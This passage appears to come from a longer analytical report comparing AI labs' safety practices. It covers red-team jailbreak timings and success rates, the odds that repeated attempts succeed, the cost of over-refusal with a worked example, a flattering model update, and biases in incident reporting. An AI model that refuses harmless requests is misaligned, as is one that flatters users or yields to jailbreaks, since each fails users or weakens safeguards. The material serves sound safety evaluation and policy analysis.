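The safeguards are getting better, though. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer one's safeguards for certain malicious requests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's red team, says this took about ten minutes for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says protection still varies across companies. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking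 in AI* reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The figures don't form a trend because they come from different models and requests, and Davies calls the time an attack takes a "pretty rough metric".

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, gives more comparable numbers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It estimates the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026, the estimate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

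Even the lower rate would be a problem if people could keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. If the company noticed the pattern and closed the account after five attempts, the chance would fall to about 7% for the OpenAI model and 25% for the Google one. The success rate per attempt may reflect a technical limit, but the company largely decides how many attempts a person gets.

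Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' investment in particular safeguards, and only a little to models becoming more capable. The team needed about 30 minutes for some of the latest models and five hours for others, depending on the company. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard includes only defences that at least one developer already uses. A lab that lacks them might say they cost too much or block too many harmless requests, but it would struggle to say they are impossible.

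Technical limits therefore explain why no lab has a failure rate of zero much better than they explain why one lab's rate is several times another's. All these figures come from people deliberately attacking a model, so they provide little evidence of how well a chatbot can recognise despair that builds up over weeks. That technical problem may be harder, and outsiders have fewer comparisons for it.

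### The cost of refusing too much

A company may knowingly accept more risk because it thinks adults should decide for themselves what to read, write and discuss. Some OpenAI staff argued this in the Replika dispute. Too much caution also does harm, since the refused requests may come from a nurse asking about dangerous drug interactions, a novelist writing about a murder or someone trying to help a suicidal friend.

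Safety tests can hide these downsides, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up when people try to get around them.

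A hypothetical example shows why both rates matter. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A stricter setting raises the share of harmful requests it refuses from 95% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests it refuses from 0.5% to 3%. The chatbot then refuses 40 more harmful requests and about 25,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 620 wrong refusals for each extra harmful request blocked. As with false alarms about violent users, the ratio is high because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but unreasonable for requests about swearing.

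A company can therefore have good reasons for a weaker filter, and it misleads nobody if it explains the choice to the people who read its safety promises. This argument doesn't justify a weaker filter when the user is a child, as in the Raine case and the allegations about Meta's chatbots. It doesn't fit the flattering update either, because OpenAI released that update on the strength of its test results and never presented flattery as something adults should be free to choose.

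Adult freedom is also a convenient principle for a company that earns more when people use its product more. One way to test the company's motive is to look at choices where respecting that freedom would reduce use. A company that cares about adults' choices should make friendly follow-up questions, notifications and memory as easy to switch off as a content filter.

### Promises about catastrophe

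Labs often define safety differently than their customers expect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets its thresholds far above harm to a single user. If this difference in definition is the main explanation, safeguards should be much stronger against weapons than against everyday harms.

Davies reports such a difference within a single model. His team took about five hours to bypass its safeguards for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. He attributes this to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards for those biological requests. FAR.AI's results fit this pattern, because OpenAI's model did well against requests about weapons while the company faced many lawsuits over conversations with distressed users.

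The explanation fails where a dispute is about a subject the lab itself chose. The disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think both concern frameworks written for catastrophic risks. Labs also make promises about everyday use, such as OpenAI's assurances to parents, and a lab can't answer a complaint about those promises by pointing to its work on biological weapons.

Where it does fit, a difference of subject tends to produce siloing. A lab that defines safety as preventing catastrophes will hire people who study catastrophes and put them in charge of the tests that can block a launch. Staff who worry about users' loneliness may then have nowhere to take their findings. Changing who reports to whom would help only a little unless the company also changed what it counted as a safety problem.

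### Whether the companies meant it

The bluntest explanation is that labs make safety promises to win over customers, recruits and governments, and don't intend to keep them when doing so costs money. Critics often call this "ethics washing". *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) uses the term for principles and policies that a company doesn't turn into regular practice. A company could meet that definition through bad organisation alone, so meeting it doesn't show that the company was insincere.

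People with sincere commitments can produce the same gap. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police, researchers, and members of companies and survivor support groups. Many were strongly committed to ethical aims, but their professions and institutions influenced which problems they noticed and which they could act on. Some concerns changed the finished system, but participants narrowed or postponed others. The study is small, relies on people's accounts of their own motives, and doesn't cover the labs. Still, it shows that a gap between principle and practice is weak evidence of bad faith.

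Crilly and colleagues found that decoupling was deliberate ("faking it") where outsiders couldn't see what a company was doing, and unintended ("muddling through") where outsiders wanted conflicting things. Deliberate decoupling depended on how managers perceived their interests, while unintended decoupling depended on how far managers agreed about what was going on around them. AI labs meet both conditions, because outsiders can't see their logs or launch records, and parents, adult users, businesses and governments want different things from a chatbot. So the research gives no reason to assume either bad faith or good faith before looking at a company's records.

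Costly decisions are better evidence of a company's priorities than its statements. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract. A company whose principles were only publicity would be unlikely to do that. But the institute's reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and a company can keep to some of its principles while compromising on others.

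People within a company may also want different things. A researcher might write a promise sincerely, a marketing team might repeat it because it sells, and an executive might set it aside a year later under pressure. There may then be no single answer to whether the company was sincere. It is usually more useful to ask who knew the promise no longer matched the product, when they knew, and whether they let the public go on believing it.

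### Which incidents the public hears about

A company with more users can have more incidents even if its product is safer. Suppose one chatbot has 900 million weekly users and seriously harms one in a million of them each week, while another has nine million users and seriously harms one in 100,000. The larger product causes 900 incidents a week and the smaller one 90. News reports would make the larger one look ten times worse, although each of its users faces a tenth of the risk.

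OpenAI has the largest product and the best-documented failures. Reporters have interviewed dozens of its employees, its leaders have testified under oath at a trial, ten states have sued it, and it has published its own account of the flattering update. Lawsuits produce documents, which lead to news stories, which encourage more lawsuits. Google also faces wrongful-death claims over its chatbot, but the public knows much less about how Google makes launch decisions.

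The lack of similar stories about a smaller lab is therefore weak evidence that it does better. The Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades, although neither has a public record of internal disputes like OpenAI's. A company that publishes nothing and bars its staff from speaking publicly can look better than one that admits its mistakes. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

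Some kinds of failure are also much easier to see. Grok's antisemitic posts appeared on a public social network, so anyone could find them within minutes, whereas a private chat usually becomes public only if the user or a relative shares it. Reporters are drawn to a death or a shooting, but probably not to thousands of people gradually seeing less of their friends.

The choice of source can also influence which explanation looks right. Employees see meetings, deadlines and disagreements between teams, so reporting based on interviews with them will tend to favour organisational causes. Companies have reason to emphasise technical limits and competition, and plaintiffs have reason to allege that executives knew. To compare labs fairly, a researcher could list every model each lab released in a year, choose several at random and ask the same questions about all of them, including any that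 drew no complaints.
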